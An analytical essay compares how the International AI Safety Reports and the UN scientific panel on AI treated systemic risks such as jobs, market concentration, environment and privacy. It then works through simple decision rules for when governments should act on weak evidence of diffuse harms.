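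The published text doesn't show why "likely to exacerbate" inequality became "could widen" it. The change could reflect interference by a government that feared the political consequences, good scientific judgment by an economist who thought the evidence too thin, or an accidental change in meaning by a copy editor who was short of space. Nobody outside the process can tell whether a company asked for a claim about its users to be cut, or what the United States wanted changed before it withdrew its support. Bengio and colleagues attribute the narrower scope of the 2026 Report to "extensive consultation", but they don't identify who wanted it narrower or whether anyone objected.

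Claims removed before publication are the hardest to study. Readers can compare a softened sentence with an older edition. But if an early draft of the 2026 Report contained a stronger warning about junior writers and a reviewer persuaded the authors to cut it, readers of the published text would not know about it.

Publishing the review comments, as the IPCC does, would settle many of these questions, though it might make officials less frank. The comments would not show claims that were softened before review, since a writer who expects 29 governments and 18 companies to read her draft may choose "could" over "likely" before she sends it to anyone.

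## Which systemic claims stayed, changed or were dropped

Of the six systemic topics in the first two editions, only labour markets still had its own section in 2026. The table compares the three editions by topic. It lists market concentration and single points of failure separately, although they shared a section, because the evidence for them was so different.

| Topic | Central claim | Main kind of evidence | 2024 and 2025 | 2026 |
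|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labour markets | AI will change many jobs and may displace workers | Exposure estimates, productivity experiments, employment studies | Section | Section |
| Global AI divide | A few countries do most AI research and own most of the computing power | Counts of researchers, models and chips | Section | No section, but parts survive elsewhere |
| Market concentration | High costs leave a few companies in control | Market shares and training costs | Shared section | No section |
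| Single points of failure | A fault in one widely used model could disrupt many sectors at once | Scenarios | Shared section | No section among the risks |
| Environment | AI's use of energy and water is growing fast | Company reports and estimates | Section | Left out |
| Privacy | AI can leak or infer personal information | Laboratory demonstrations | Section | Left out |
| Copyright | Training on protected works may break the law and discourage creators | Legal analysis and audits of datasets | Section | Left out |
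| Human autonomy | Reliance on AI may weaken people's judgement | Experiments, surveys, company figures | No section | New section |

In his closing note to the Interim Report, Bengio wrote that the next edition should cover the AI divide and the environment in more detail. The environment section grew from just over a page to eleven in the 2025 Report, making it the longest in its category, but the following year's report dropped both topics.

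Bengio and colleagues acknowledge the narrower scope in a footnote, which gives bias, environmental impacts, privacy and copyright as examples of what they left out. (Bias had been classed as a malfunction, not a systemic risk.) The footnote doesn't mention the AI divide or market concentration. The Report still covers part of the divide, with a map of AI use by country and a warning that rich countries will probably benefit sooner. It retains less about market concentration. India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, writes in a foreword that the Report covers "concentration of power", but no section has that title.

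The closest match for single points of failure is now the risk management chapter's section on helping society absorb shocks, for example by strengthening critical infrastructure. This is a different subject, because hospitals can prepare for a software failure without anyone knowing how many of them depend on the same model. The 2025 Report had already noted that data on where single points of failure lie were only starting to appear.

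Some claims about labour were also dropped, although the topic itself stayed. The 2025 labour section warned about workers' autonomy because employers were already using narrow AI to assign tasks and monitor staff in warehouses and call centres. It cited workplace studies in which this often harmed workers' wellbeing. The 2026 labour section doesn't mention it, even though that edition introduced a section on autonomy. Bengio and colleagues may have left it out because the software was narrow AI, but the new section relies partly on a study of bowel-scanning software, which is narrow AI too.

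The 2026 Report dropped some reassuring evidence as well as alarming material. Its labour section omits a survey cited in the 2025 Report, in which 27% of businesses that used AI said it had replaced some of their workers' tasks. Only 5% reported any change in employment, and more than half of those changes were increases.

### Extreme job loss

The 2024 edition described the idea of a collapse in the demand for labour as "relatively fringe", while the 2026 edition presented it as one side of an open disagreement. Some economists may have changed their minds in between, but the two editions don't describe quite the same claim.

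The Interim Report applied the phrase to scenarios in which AI automates work on a mass scale and demand for labour falls dramatically. An economist who calls such a scenario fringe is judging how likely it is. The main text of the 2026 Report instead attributes a conditional claim to some economists: if AI surpasses people at nearly all tasks, wages and employment could fall significantly. An economist can accept this claim and still doubt that AI will ever reach that level.

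Suppose 90 out of 100 economists agree that wages would fall if AI could do nearly everything, but only five expect AI to reach that point within 20 years. It would be accurate to call the scenario fringe and also to call the conditional claim close to a consensus, even if no economist had changed their mind.

The summary of the 2026 Report makes it easier to miss that the economists' argument depends on AI surpassing people at nearly everything. In the summary, they argue that "widespread automation" could significantly reduce employment and wages, which sounds much closer to what is already happening. A reader who remembered the word "fringe" from 2024 could easily conclude that the danger had grown.

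In the Interim Report, Bengio also explained that little economic research had considered the extreme case, and that the research that had done so assumed AI could do virtually all knowledge work more cheaply than people. He added that some jobs might survive even then, because customers might prefer a human or society might want one in control. The 2026 labour section keeps the assumption about cost but drops the point about human preferences, which is the main reason to think wages might not collapse completely.

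### Privacy

The privacy sections documented few victims. The Interim Report warned that a chatbot that learns from its conversations might reveal one user's words to another, but added that there were "no well-documented cases of this occurring". The 2025 Report said more broadly that no major AI company had reported a high-profile leak of user data. The 2026 Report has no privacy section, so readers can't tell from that edition alone whether researchers had by then found widespread violations, had looked and found none, or had not looked.

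Neither reassurance covered the kind of violation that is hardest to detect, which is using a language model to infer sensitive facts about individuals. Bengio had also warned about this in 2024. Suppose a landlord pastes an applicant's public posts into a chatbot, asks whether she is likely to be pregnant, and lets the flat to somebody else. No data has leaked, so no company has anything to report, and the applicant receives an ordinary rejection. The lack of reported leaks was fair evidence that large leaks were rare, but it was no evidence of how often people made such inferences.

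### Did the best-supported claims survive?

Market concentration was dropped, though it would probably have stayed if topics had been chosen for the strength of their evidence. The 2025 Report cited the dominance of three cloud computing companies and models that cost hundreds of millions of dollars to develop. The evidence on copyright was also fairly concrete. The Interim Report cited an audit in which about 60% of popular datasets in the most widely used open collections had wrong or missing licence information. The evidence on autonomy was weaker than either, and researchers hadn't agreed on what "autonomy" meant.

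Much of the strong evidence in the old category was about conditions that might lead to harm, rather than harm itself. Market shares, for example, are evidence of dependence on a few companies, but three companies could dominate cloud computing and still serve everyone well. Similarly, data about licences cannot settle whether training on a copyrighted novel is lawful, which is a question for judges.

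Energy is a better test, because a power station's emissions do some damage whoever uses the electricity, and electricity can be metered. But a meter measures what a whole building uses, and a data centre may run AI, email and video in the same building. Bengio therefore had to combine two estimates in 2025. Data centres and data networks produced about 1% of the world's energy-related greenhouse gas emissions, and AI accounted for 10–28% of the energy used in data centres:

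1% × 10% = 0.1%

1% × 28% = 0.28%

This calculation assumes that AI's share of network traffic equals its share of data centres' energy use. Networks used about as much electricity as data centres in 2022, so if AI accounted for hardly any of the traffic, the true range might be about half as high. Forecasts were even less certain, with estimates of American data centres' electricity use in 2030 ranging from 270 to 930 terawatt-hours.

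Even so, an estimate that may be wrong by a factor of five is better evidence than there is for autonomy, which has no agreed unit of measurement. The strength of the evidence therefore can't explain why the report dropped the first topic and added autonomy.

### The scope of "emerging risks"

The stated reason for the change is scope. Bengio and colleagues define emerging risks as those that "arise at the frontier of AI capabilities", and give three reasons for focusing on them:

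- Uncertainty is high there, so careful analysis is especially valuable.
- The declaration from the Bletchley Park summit had emphasised the frontier, and in particular misuse, control and cybersecurity.
- A narrower report would complement others with a broader remit, including the UN panel's.

The first of these reasons favours topics with weaker evidence, which reverses the usual practice. Bengio and colleagues write that they chose emerging risks because the evidence dilemma is most acute "where scientific understanding is thinnest". By that rule, autonomy should be included because data on it are lacking, while market shares can be left to others because the data are good. The rule makes sense for a report meant to help governments act under uncertainty, but it also means that the systemic claims in the 2026 Report should look weaker on average than those in the earlier editions, even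 if the writers were just as careful.

The frontier requirement is harder to reconcile with the result. Some of the topics that went are closely tied to the most advanced models. In the Interim Report, Bengio estimated that the largest training run of 2023 used about 40 gigawatt-hours of electricity. If the figure tripled every year until 2030, a single run would use more than half of what all American data centres had used in 2022:

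40 GWh × 3⁷ ≈ 87,000 GWh, or roughly 90 TWh

Few companies and countries can build frontier models, mainly because of the cost. The effects of AI on hiring and companionship depend less on having the newest models. A publisher can stop hiring junior writers because of a two-year-old model, and being likeable matters more for an AI companion than being highly capable.

One defence of the selection is that emerging risks come from what AI can do, whereas energy use comes from building and running it. That rule would exclude the environment, and perhaps concentration. It would keep the forecasts of mass job losses, which depend on future capabilities. But it would not obviously keep AI companions, and it would not obviously exclude privacy, since a better model can infer more about a stranger from her posts. The scope rule probably guided the selection, but the writers must have made several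 choices that it did not settle.

The UN panel that the 2026 Report was meant to complement had published nothing when the Report came out in February. For the next five months, governments that wanted a current international review of AI's environmental effects had to go back to the 2025 Report.

### Whether disagreement removed topics

The report dropped the topic of market concentration, even though in 2025 Bengio described the view that the market for general-purpose AI was highly concentrated as a "consensus". It kept the topic of jobs, on which economists openly disagreed. A report that needs broad support might avoid subjects its contributors argue about, but that would not explain these two choices.

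There is little sign of corporate pressure either. Microsoft and Google might have preferred not to have their share of cloud computing published, but the 2025 Report published it after Microsoft and Google DeepMind had reviewed the draft. The same two reviewers saw the 2026 draft. The review comments are unpublished, so a private objection remains possible. The need for agreement seems to explain softened sentences better than it explains missing topics.

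Scope is the best of the three explanations, though it fits only loosely. A government would be misreading the Report if it took the two remaining topics to be the most serious or best-proven systemic harms. Nothing in the Report suggests that the environmental or privacy risks had shrunk.

### What the UN panel took up

The UN General Assembly set up the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in 2025, with 40 members who serve in a personal capacity. The panel published its *Preliminary Report* in July 2026. The UN's page for the report lists seven domains, from AI science to child safety. According to the page, the next annual report will inform a meeting of governments in New York in May 2027.

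The panel is not a fully independent check on Bengio's series. Bengio co-chairs it, and at least four other members have written for or advised the series: Hoda Heidari, Teresa Ludermir, Balaraman Ravindran and Bernhard Schölkopf. The panel's preliminary report also cites the 2026 Report repeatedly. When the two reports agree, the agreement may come from the same people and studies.

The UN panel covers the AI divide more fully than any other topic that Bengio and colleagues left out. It reports that 75% of the computing power of the 500 largest known AI clusters is in the United States and 15% is in China. American institutions produced 59 notable models in 2025, Chinese institutions 35, and the rest of the world 13. The panel also considers who can influence AI, as well as who has access to it. It cites a UN estimate that 118 countries, mostly in the global South, take no part in the main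 discussions about governing AI.

On market concentration, the UN panel looks further up the supply chain than the 2025 Report did. At several steps, one company has at least 80% of the world market, as ASML does for the machines that print the most advanced chips and TSMC does for making those chips. The panel worries that dominant companies could charge high prices, that countries which tax labour could lose revenue, and that political power could become concentrated in too few hands. Under this heading, it doesn't list the risk that many hospitals using the same model could fail at once.

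The UN panel's passage on the environment is short and has no estimate of AI's total energy use or emissions. The panel states that the impacts are growing significantly, and it adds electronic waste and pressure on critical minerals to the familiar list of energy, water and carbon. It lists the lack of standardised measurement as an evidence gap. It plans a separate brief on the subject. For now, the January 2025 edition of the International AI Safety Report is the more detailed source.

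The privacy claim changed. Bengio had mainly discussed leaks and individual snoopers, but the UN panel is more concerned with governments and companies that use AI to watch whole populations. It calls the collection and reuse of data a "formidable challenge to the right to privacy". One source it cites on data collection is a study of how computer vision research contributes to surveillance technology. The study is good evidence that the capacity for surveillance has grown, but much weaker evidence about general-purpose AI, because a camera system that recognises faces usually does little else.

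Copyright harm had its own section in two editions of Bengio's series, but neither body now covers it in any depth. The panel says legal clarity about training data would attract investment and asks how copyright law should adapt. It doesn't assess whether writers or artists have lost income.

### Whether the UN panel's claims are firmer

The UN panel's headline claims are often firmer than those in the 2026 Report, but mostly not because the panel had better evidence. For example, the panel writes that AI "can undermine critical thinking" when it replaces mental effort, but cites only Gerlich's survey, which could not establish causation. The 2026 Report cited the same survey but called the research "nascent" and asked for further studies.

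The report also describes a randomised experiment with nearly a thousand secondary school students in Türkiye. Students who practised mathematics with an ordinary chatbot did 48% better during practice than students without AI, but did worse when tested later. Students with a tutor designed to give hints improved by 127% during practice and largely avoided the later harm. Because the researchers assigned the tools at random, the experiment is much stronger evidence than the survey that some uses of AI can interfere with learning. It also suggests that the design of the tool matters a great deal.

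The UN panel contrasts the fall in employment among young Americans in exposed occupations with the near-zero effects in Denmark. It treats the contrast as "evidence that the same technology can produce different outcomes" under different institutions. That may be true, but these studies can't establish it, because the apparent difference between the countries could come from the methods used. The American study measures exposure, while the Danish one mainly measures adoption, and young workers' share of exposed jobs fell in Denmark too.

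The panel's productivity forecast has a similar problem. The main text gives 1.2% a year as AI's expected addition to American productivity growth by 2030, but a footnote gives that figure as economists' median forecast for total productivity growth. If productivity would have grown by 0.8% a year without AI, the footnote's version leaves 0.4 percentage points for AI, a third of the figure in the main text.

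Some of the UN panel's strongest statements go further than the cases it cites. The panel writes that deepfakes have "heavily influenced" elections. But in its one example where a court annulled the result, in Romania, the evidence the panel describes is about how often a platform showed test accounts material supporting one candidate. The platform disputed this, and the panel acknowledges that the legal argument continues. Bengio and colleagues had been more cautious, judging the use of AI for manipulation "documented but not yet widespread". The panel's summary also links flattering chatbots to "documented deaths", but its later pages describe the chatbots' role as an allegation in court cases.

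The UN panel is more careful in other places. It warns that companies may blame AI for layoffs they would have made anyway, a caution missing from the 2026 labour section. It is also franker in its list of evidence gaps than in its headlines. There it says that current research allows no clear conclusion about the shape of AI's effects on the labour market, and that science can't yet say whether time saved on individual tasks will add up to growth across the economy. It finds little evidence on whether AI governance measures work. It also calls the path from one person's use of AI to effects on a whole society "poorly understood", because existing studies are snapshots. This is close to what Bengio and colleagues had concluded about autonomy five months earlier.

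The difference in tone may come partly from length. The panel covers the whole economy in about two pages, and writers usually cut caveats first when space is short. It may also come from the panel's disclaimer, which frees members from having to endorse every point, as the disclaimer in the Carnegie Endowment paper does.

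## When weak evidence is enough to act on

Governments sometimes have good reason to act before a finding is firm. A doctor who suspects bacterial meningitis gives antibiotics before the laboratory confirms it, because an unnecessary dose usually does little harm and waiting may make the treatment useless. She still records the diagnosis as "suspected" in her notes.

Whether to state that AI has reduced junior hiring depends only on the evidence, but whether to act also depends on how bad the harm would be, the drawbacks of the remedy and whether there will be a second chance. People confuse the two questions. A minister may hear "not proven" as "no need to act", and a worried scientist may write "likely" instead of "possible" because she thinks action would be wise. The International AI Safety Reports make no policy recommendations, so they cover only the question about evidence. In Transformer's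 *Yoshua Bengio*, an article about the 2026 Report, Bengio said that this "puts the ball in the hands of the policymakers".

### The argument against waiting for proof

The evidence dilemma describes a choice without settling it. The argument for acting before there is proof has three premises:

- Proof of a diffuse harm comes only after the harm.
- Some of the harm is hard to reverse.
- Early measures work better than late ones.

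If all three premises are true, a government should not insist on conclusive proof, because by the time it acts, some of the damage will be permanent and the best remedies will no longer work. How well the premises hold depends on the harm, and differs considerably between junior hiring and children's learning.

Proof about junior hiring has come late. Young workers in jobs exposed to AI had been falling behind for years before economists could show that interest rates were not the whole explanation, and nobody has yet measured how much of this AI caused. The harm is partly reversible, since a publisher that stopped hiring beginners can start again. But the people it turned away will then be competing with newer graduates, and some may never catch up. The premise about early measures is weak because the measures themselves may not work. Bengio and colleagues note that studies of retraining,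 a common proposal, show mixed results, and if a course doesn't help people find work, starting it two years earlier won't change that.

Strong evidence on how chatbots affect children's learning can come much sooner. Before giving every pupil a chatbot, a school system can run a randomised trial like the one in Türkiye, where students who had practised with an ordinary chatbot later did worse in a test. But a short trial can't show whether the loss lasts. Bengio and colleagues note that early use of AI may influence how children's skills and habits develop, and that lasting changes are hard to tell from temporary adjustments. A ten-year-old who learns no fractions for a term can probably catch up, but one who never gets used to working things out alone may not. There is little long-term research on this.

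Acting early looks more promising in schools than in the labour market. Students whose chatbot gave hints instead of answers largely avoided the harm, so a school could get much of the protection by choosing that kind of chatbot before it signs a contract. But governments could also get better evidence on learning fairly quickly, which weakens the case for acting now. On hiring, they would have to act without proof, and they know of few measures that work.

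Even if all the premises hold, they show only that governments shouldn't demand conclusive proof. They don't justify any particular measure, and false alarms can do harm. A ban on chatbots in Turkish schools would also have removed the tutor that gave hints and helped students during practice. Even the prospect of a rule can do harm. *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans, 2024) cites research in which patenting of implants fell by 35% after it became possible that product liability law would be extended.

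Early rules may also entrench poor measures. Some AI rules apply only to models trained with more than a certain amount of computing power. Bengio and colleagues warn that such thresholds may become less effective, because developers can now improve a model by using more computing power when it answers. Major laws typically take years to pass and may take years more to correct.

Some harms are also cheaper to repair than to prevent. If £5 million of summer classes would bring pupils back to where they would have been, it makes little sense to spend £20 million keeping chatbots out of classrooms. But a government can only repair a harm if it can find the victims. It can find pupils who have fallen behind in arithmetic by testing them, but no test can identify the graduate who would have got a job that a publisher never advertised.

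### A rule for deciding

A simple rule takes account of both the uncertainty and the cost. A government should act if

p × L > C

where p is the probability that the harm is real, L is the loss that the measure would avoid if it is, and C is the cost of the measure. A more severe harm raises L but not p.

Suppose a government is considering a subsidy for firms that hire beginners in exposed occupations. The subsidy would cost £30 million. If AI really is shutting beginners out, it would save them £100 million in lost earnings. An official who puts the probability of this at 40% should support the subsidy:

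0.4 × £100 million = £40 million, which is more than £30 million

She should support it even though she thinks the harm is probably not real. Any probability above 30% would be enough.

A policy may prevent only a small part of a large harm. If a retraining scheme at the same price would save beginners only £20 million, it would be a bad investment even if everyone were certain that AI was to blame. A study of how to make retraining work might improve that return, but another study of AI and hiring could not.

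This rule compares acting now with never acting, but a government can usually also wait. Suppose a free study would settle the question in a year, and waiting for it would reduce the saving from £100 million to £80 million.

| | Act now | Wait a year |
|---|---|---|
| Harm is real (40%) | £100m − £30m = £70m | £80m − £30m = £50m |
| Harm is not real (60%) | −£30m | £0 |
| Average | £10m | £20m |

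Waiting is better here, although acting now also passes the rule. As long as the measure would still be worth taking a year later, waiting for a study that settles the question wins when

p × loss from the delay < (1 − p) × cost of the measure

In the example, that is £8 million against £18 million. Acting now would be the better choice only if the delay cost more than £45 million.

The result changes if the study is likely to be inconclusive. Suppose it has only a one in four chance of settling the question, and otherwise the government introduces the subsidy a year late with the probability still at 40%. Acting late on the same evidence is worth £2 million on average:

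(0.4 × £80 million) − £30 million = £2 million

(¼ × £20 million) + (¾ × £2 million) = £6.5 million

That is less than the £10 million from acting now. The evidence on hiring looks more like this case, because more than three years of payroll records have not settled the cause and another year of them probably wouldn't either. A school trial is more likely to give a clear answer within a year, so waiting is easier to defend there, provided somebody runs the trial.

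Climate economists face a similar choice. An exercise in *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026) compares acting now with waiting for a better estimate of how strongly the climate responds to emissions. Waiting can be best when scientists learn fast and the climate changes slowly, but early action is better when they learn slowly and a tipping point may come soon.

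### Learning by using the technology

A government can also learn about a harm by letting people use the technology and watching what happens. Gans shows that this can justify faster adoption even when the technology looks like a bad bet. Suppose an AI tool brings a benefit of 1 each year, and there is a 40% chance that it also does damage of 3 each year. On average, the first year makes a loss:

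1 − (0.4 × 3) = −0.2

But if a year of full use reveals whether the tool is harmful, and people can stop using it, they will continue only in the 60% of cases where it is safe, so the second year is worth 0.6 on average and the two years together are worth 0.4. If they can't stop, the second year loses another 0.2 and the total is −0.4.

The basic version of Gans's model fits diffuse harms badly because it assumes that wide use will reveal the damage. In the model, seeing no harm after wide use is reassuring. For junior hiring it is only weakly reassuring, since nobody sees the vacancies that never appear. Very wide use may even make the harm harder to detect, because once every publisher uses AI, economists have no publishers without it for comparison.

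Partial adoption is therefore probably the best way to learn about a diffuse harm. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, the economists Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman similarly find that adoption should be gradual when society learns about the risks over time.

Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, allow for learning both from use and from the passage of time. They recommend a cap on how fast use can grow, which the regulator adjusts as evidence arrives. A company that doesn't bear all the harm it causes will tend to expand too fast, and the cap prevents this. A company that grows more slowly than the cap allows may be keeping its options open in case of bad news, and society benefits from that caution too. The cap therefore gives the best worst-case guarantee, even if the regulator doesn't know what the company has learned.

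An education ministry could apply this directly by allowing an AI tutor in 5% of schools in the first year and, if test results hold up, in 20% the next. Capping the use of AI in publishing seems much harder, because every writer can open a chatbot on her own laptop. A trial period is also of little use unless somebody can still reject the technology at the end. In the model of how firms adopt AI in *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), pilots likewise have value only if they can affect the later decision.

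### The debate over evidence-based AI policy

Rishi Bommasani and 16 co-authors took a fairly moderate position in *A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2024). They argued that risks should meet "a high evidentiary standard" before policymakers pursue "highly committal" policy, and called for research on marginal risk, the risk that AI adds to that of existing technology.

Martin Casado, a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI, argues in *Base AI Policy on Evidence, Not Existential Angst* (2024) that governments should depart from existing rules only once they understand AI's marginal risks. He cites two fears as false alarms. Many people thought OpenAI's GPT-2 model was too dangerous to release, but by 2024 far more powerful models had been in use for years with little effect on security threats. People also feared that deepfakes would skew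 the 2024 US presidential election, but he had seen no meaningful example of this.

Casado is right to ask about marginal risk, because that means asking what would have happened without AI. But most of his examples are harms that people would expect to notice. If nobody notices a wave of attacks, that is fairly good evidence that there wasn't one. A slow fall in hiring can go unnoticed whether or not AI is causing it, so a government that waits until it understands the marginal risk may wait indefinitely.

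Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, reply that a very high standard makes evidence harder to get. Companies choose what to disclose, and researchers learn more about effects that are easy to measure, so a government that relies only on existing evidence will neglect effects that are harder to measure. They distinguish between substantive regulation, which limits what developers can do with their systems, and process regulation, which limits how they do it. In the food industry, a ban on an ingredient is substantive, while a requirement to print nutrition facts is a process rule. They accept that limited understanding can be a good reason to postpone a ban, but they think it is a reason to introduce process rules now, because these rules produce the missing evidence.

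The two groups disagree less than the titles suggest, since both would allow a high standard for the most restrictive policies. Bommasani and Casper both belonged to the writing group of the 2026 Report. The groups still disagree mainly about how specific governments should be about collecting evidence and how soon they should start. Casper and colleagues consider the 2024 proposals too vague to guide anyone. They also criticise five of the 17 authors for not disclosing ties to companies that regulation might affect. That criticism is a reason to read the article carefully, but it doesn't refute the article.

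Casper and colleagues also compare some calls for more evidence with the tobacco industry's delaying tactics, as does Hiscott's *Smokescreen* (2025). The comparison is a fair warning about motives, but the state of the evidence differs. The US Surgeon General had already concluded in 1964 that smoking caused lung cancer in men, whereas economists with no stake in the answer still regard AI's effect on junior hiring as an open question.

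Some newer work would shift the burden of proof to those promoting a technology. *Regulating AI* (2026), a study of policy in US states, describes a precautionary approach in which they must show that the technology's benefits justify its spread. This would stop companies from profiting from a lack of evidence about harms, but AI's benefits to society can be as diffuse as its harms. A rule barring schools from using a chatbot until someone proves that it improves children's lives could keep a good tutoring tool out of classrooms for decades.

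*Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (2026) responds to the 2026 Report by arguing that public institutions should not dismiss harms because data are incomplete, or overstate how certain those harms are. *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (2026) applies a test from EU law to demands for evidence. The demands must be suitable, necessary and not excessively burdensome. By that test, it might be reasonable to ask a large company for usage figures it already collects, but not to ask a start-up with five staff for a ten-year study of children.

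### Why a strict standard can reward not looking

Bengio and colleagues explain that companies have less incentive to invest in safety when harms are diffuse, delayed or difficult to trace. Suppose a homework chatbot slightly weakens children's arithmetic. Each child loses too little for a parent to sue. The effect appears in exam results years later, when the managers who approved the product may have left. By then each child has used four other chatbots, so nobody can tell which one did the damage. Meanwhile, a rival that skipped the safety tests may have taken the company's customers.

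These conditions also make it unattractive to find out. Suppose a study of the chatbot's effects would cost £1 million. There is a 30% chance that it would find harm, which would force the company to spend £10 million on a redesign:

£1 million + (0.3 × £10 million) = £4 million

If the government acts only on proof and nobody else has the data, the company can avoid this expected cost by not doing the study. The stricter the standard of proof, the safer skipping the study is for the company. Yet if the redesign would save children £50 million in later earnings, the study would be worth £15 million to them on average.

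The law can strengthen this incentive. Casper and colleagues quote legal advice warning companies that an engineer's email about a possible design fault may later be used against them in court. They also cite *Grimshaw v. Ford*, a 1981 American judgment, as a precedent for companies losing cases after discussing risks in internal documents. *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof* (2026) finds that lawsuits about AI often fail before trial because claimants outside a company need evidence to obtain its documents, but need the documents to get that evidence.

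*Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) gives little support to the fear that companies could also influence regulators by overwhelming them with technical material. The study analysed 2,664 public comments on 40 American regulatory proposals and requests for information related to AI. In comments of the same length, businesses supplied less evidence than other groups, while universities, civil society groups and government bodies cited more research and legal sources. The study counted citations, so it can't show whether businesses withheld relevant data.

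### Requiring evidence or restricting products

A government that worries about chatbots in schools could require companies to report on their effects, introduce them gradually or ban them.

| Policy | Cost if chatbots are harmless | Protection if they are harmful | What it reveals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Required reports | Staff time and paperwork | None until somebody acts on the reports | How pupils use chatbots and perhaps how they perform |
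| Gradual introduction | Some pupils wait for a useful tool | Fewer pupils affected at first | How schools with chatbots compare with schools without them |
| Ban | All pupils lose a useful tool at school | Protection at school but not at home | Very little about use in class |

Requiring evidence is usually cheaper than restricting a product, so under the decision rule it is justified at a lower probability of harm. In the subsidy example, waiting for a conclusive study was worth £20 million and acting at once was worth £10 million. The government could therefore spend up to £10 million to make such a study possible, even if it did not yet intend to restrict anything.

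Casper and colleagues list 15 such policies, including model registration, independent risk assessments and whistleblower protection. They answer the objection about cost by noting that leading developers have already promised to do some of the most burdensome things on the list. Another objection is that the information might lead to stricter rules later. They reply that this would happen only if the evidence persuaded policymakers, and that evidence is meant to inform their decisions.

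The most important policy on the list for diffuse harms is regular reporting on how people use a system after release and what effects it has. Of the seven jurisdictions that Casper and colleagues compared in February 2025, only the EU required this. But even good reports from AI developers would miss much of the effect on jobs. A developer may know that a publisher uses its model to draft leaflets, but not that the publisher has left three junior posts vacant. Employers would have to supply that information.

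Governments can also ignore the results that companies are required to report. One safeguard is to decide in advance what evidence would trigger which measure. Bengio and colleagues describe "if-then" commitments, in which developers promise extra safeguards if a model reaches a certain level of capability. A government could, for example, promise to start subsidizing junior hiring if young workers in exposed jobs fall a further 5% behind within two years. People who disagree about whether that will happen could still agree on the promise.
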